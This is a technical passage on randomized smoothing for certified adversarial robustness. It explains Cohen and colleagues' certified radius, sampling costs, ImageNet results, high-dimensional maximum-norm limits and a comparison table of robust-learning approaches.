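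The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let q be the probability of this label. With two classes and q > 1/2, Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every point within Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

of x. For σ = 0.5, a probability of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16. With more classes, R is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the largest probability and Φ⁻¹ of the second largest.

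The proof looks for the most dangerous base classifier:

1. Fix a step δ. The only information about f is that it errs on a fraction 1 − q of the noise around x. The vote at x + δ fails if f errs on at least half of the noise there.
2. To do the most damage, f should place its errors where noise around x + δ is most likely compared with noise around x. This ratio grows in the direction of δ, so the worst error region is a half-space perpendicular to δ.
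3. That half-space has its boundary at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(q) from x. The vote stays correct as long as |δ| is smaller.

For a linear base classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the certified radius R equals the distance to the boundary. In the earlier half-space example, Gaussian noise with a typical length of r in 3,072 dimensions has σ = 0.018r and produces an error of 0.28%. The certified radius is then 2.77σ = 0.05r, the true distance to the boundary. Robustness to noise of typical length r therefore certifies worst-case robustness here to perturbations up to a twentieth of that length.

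Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from q alone, since the half-space would be a counterexample.

Smoothing avoids the exponential factor in the volume-ratio lemma because it compares two copies of the same noise distribution that are a short step apart and overlap substantially, whereas the lemma compares two balls of very different volume. At q = 99%, the noise is about 24 times as long as the certified radius, which corresponds to a tolerance of γ = 24. Even at that tolerance, the lemma would require a noise error below 10⁻⁵⁵ in 3,072 dimensions.

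A program cannot compute q exactly for a network, so it estimates q from random samples. If f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 3.81σ. Even if f gives every copy the same label, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies and 5σ about 24 million. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can cause many more abstentions by moving inputs to where the vote is nearly tied, even inside the certified radius.

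These are the ImageNet results of 2019, with the best σ for each radius. The last column converts the Euclidean radius into the largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside it, in brightness levels out of 255:

| Euclidean radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Maximum-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
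| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

Later methods improved on these figures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that trains the base classifier adversarially, chooses σ to maximize the certified radius, or uses asymmetric noise to certify regions that are longer in some directions than in others.

### The maximum norm in high dimensions

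The conversion in the table is the weak point of Gaussian smoothing. A change of s in every pixel has Euclidean length s√p, so certifying a maximum-norm radius of s requires R ≥ s√p. For s = 8/255, this is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet images with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours. Since 100,000 samples certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, which is more than three times the range of pixel values.

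However, higher resolution alone does not make the problem harder. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies √p by 4, but averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels also reduces the noise by a factor of 4. If the extra pixels only make the picture finer, σ can grow in proportion to √p and the certified maximum-norm radius stays the same. The difficulty is that the image has to remain recognizable under noise far larger than s.

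Changing the noise distribution does not avoid this growth. Let the noise η have mean zero and an average variance of σ² per pixel. For a random vector v of signs, v·η has variance pσ² on average, so some v gives a variance of at most pσ². Moving every pixel by s, with the signs of that v, shifts the noisy input's dot product with v by ps, which is at least k = s√p/σ standard deviations. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, for k > 1 some half-space has a noise error of at most 1/(1 + (k−1)²) at x but errs on at least half of the noise after the step. For k = 11, the noise error at x is below 1%, but the vote after the step can be wrong.

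A certificate that relies only on a noise error of 1% therefore requires σ > s√p/11 for every noise distribution. At 8/255 on ImageNet, this bound is 1.1, still more than the full range of pixel values. Gaussian noise requires σ of 5.2 at the same error level, so a better distribution could reduce the noise by at most a factor of about 5.

This bound applies to arbitrary base classifiers, and a method that uses more information about f can do better. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* reports a line of negative results for randomized smoothing, and Ashtiani and colleagues cite two 2020 works that identify cases where it fails.

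### The cases compared

The following table includes the strict problem for comparison. Sample bounds leave out constants, the confidence term and further logarithms, and β is the smaller of α and γr. The bound for the strict problem is the agnostic rate from the September 2026 preprint by Hanneke and Shaeiri. Earlier general bounds could be exponential in d. The tolerant rows assume balls in Euclidean space. "None" in the last column means the guarantee allows a robust risk of 1 for general classifiers, though a particular output may be far more robust.

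| Case | Benchmark | Loss of the learner | Assumption on H | Proper | Sample bound | Work per prediction | Guarantee against a worst-case adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict robust learning | best R_U | robust, radius r | finite d | not in general | d/ε² (since 2026) | vote over many hypotheses | R_U at most best R_U + ε |
| Perturb-and-smooth | some h with R_V = 0 | robust, radius r | finite d | no | (1+1/γ)^p · d/ε | vote over nearby points | R_U at most ε |
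| Tolerant compression | best R_V | robust, radius r | finite d | no | d·p·log(1+1/γ)/ε² | large vote, repeated at nearby points | R_U at most best R_V + ε |
| RERM-and-Discretize | best R_V | robust, radius r | finite d | no | d·p·log(2+1/γ)/ε² | rounding and one evaluation | R_U at most best R_V + ε |
| RERM at the larger radius | best R_V | robust, radius r | finite d, regular at α | yes | d·p·log(3+4r/β)/ε² | one evaluation | R_U at most best R_V + ε |
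| Transductive learning | some h with zero loss at radius 2r | error on a perturbed batch | finite d | yes | d/ε | one search of H per batch | at most a fraction ε of the batch wrong |
| Boosting a barely robust learner | some target with R_U = 0 | robust, radius r | a barely robust learner exists | no | depends on that learner | checks whether labels are constant on a ball | R_U at most ε |
| ρ-loss, same level | best R_ρ | ρ-loss | finite d is not enough for proper learning | not in general | none for proper learners | one evaluation if proper | none |
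| ρ-loss, stricter benchmark | best R_ρ′ with ρ′ < ρ | ρ-loss | finite d | yes | d·log(d/(ρ−ρ′))/ε² | one evaluation | none |
| RERM under the ρ-loss | best R_U | ρ-loss, ρ > 0 | finite d | yes | d·log(d/ρ)/ε² | one evaluation | none |
| Gradual loss | best expected loss | Lipschitz with constant L | finite d | yes | d·L²·log(L/ε)/ε² | one evaluation | none |
| Plain average | best average loss | average over noise | finite d | yes | d/ε² | one evaluation | none |
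| Gaussian smoothing | none | vote under noise | none | no | none | 100 noisy copies to predict, 100,000 to certify | radius σ·Φ⁻¹(q) around each certified input, with high confidence |
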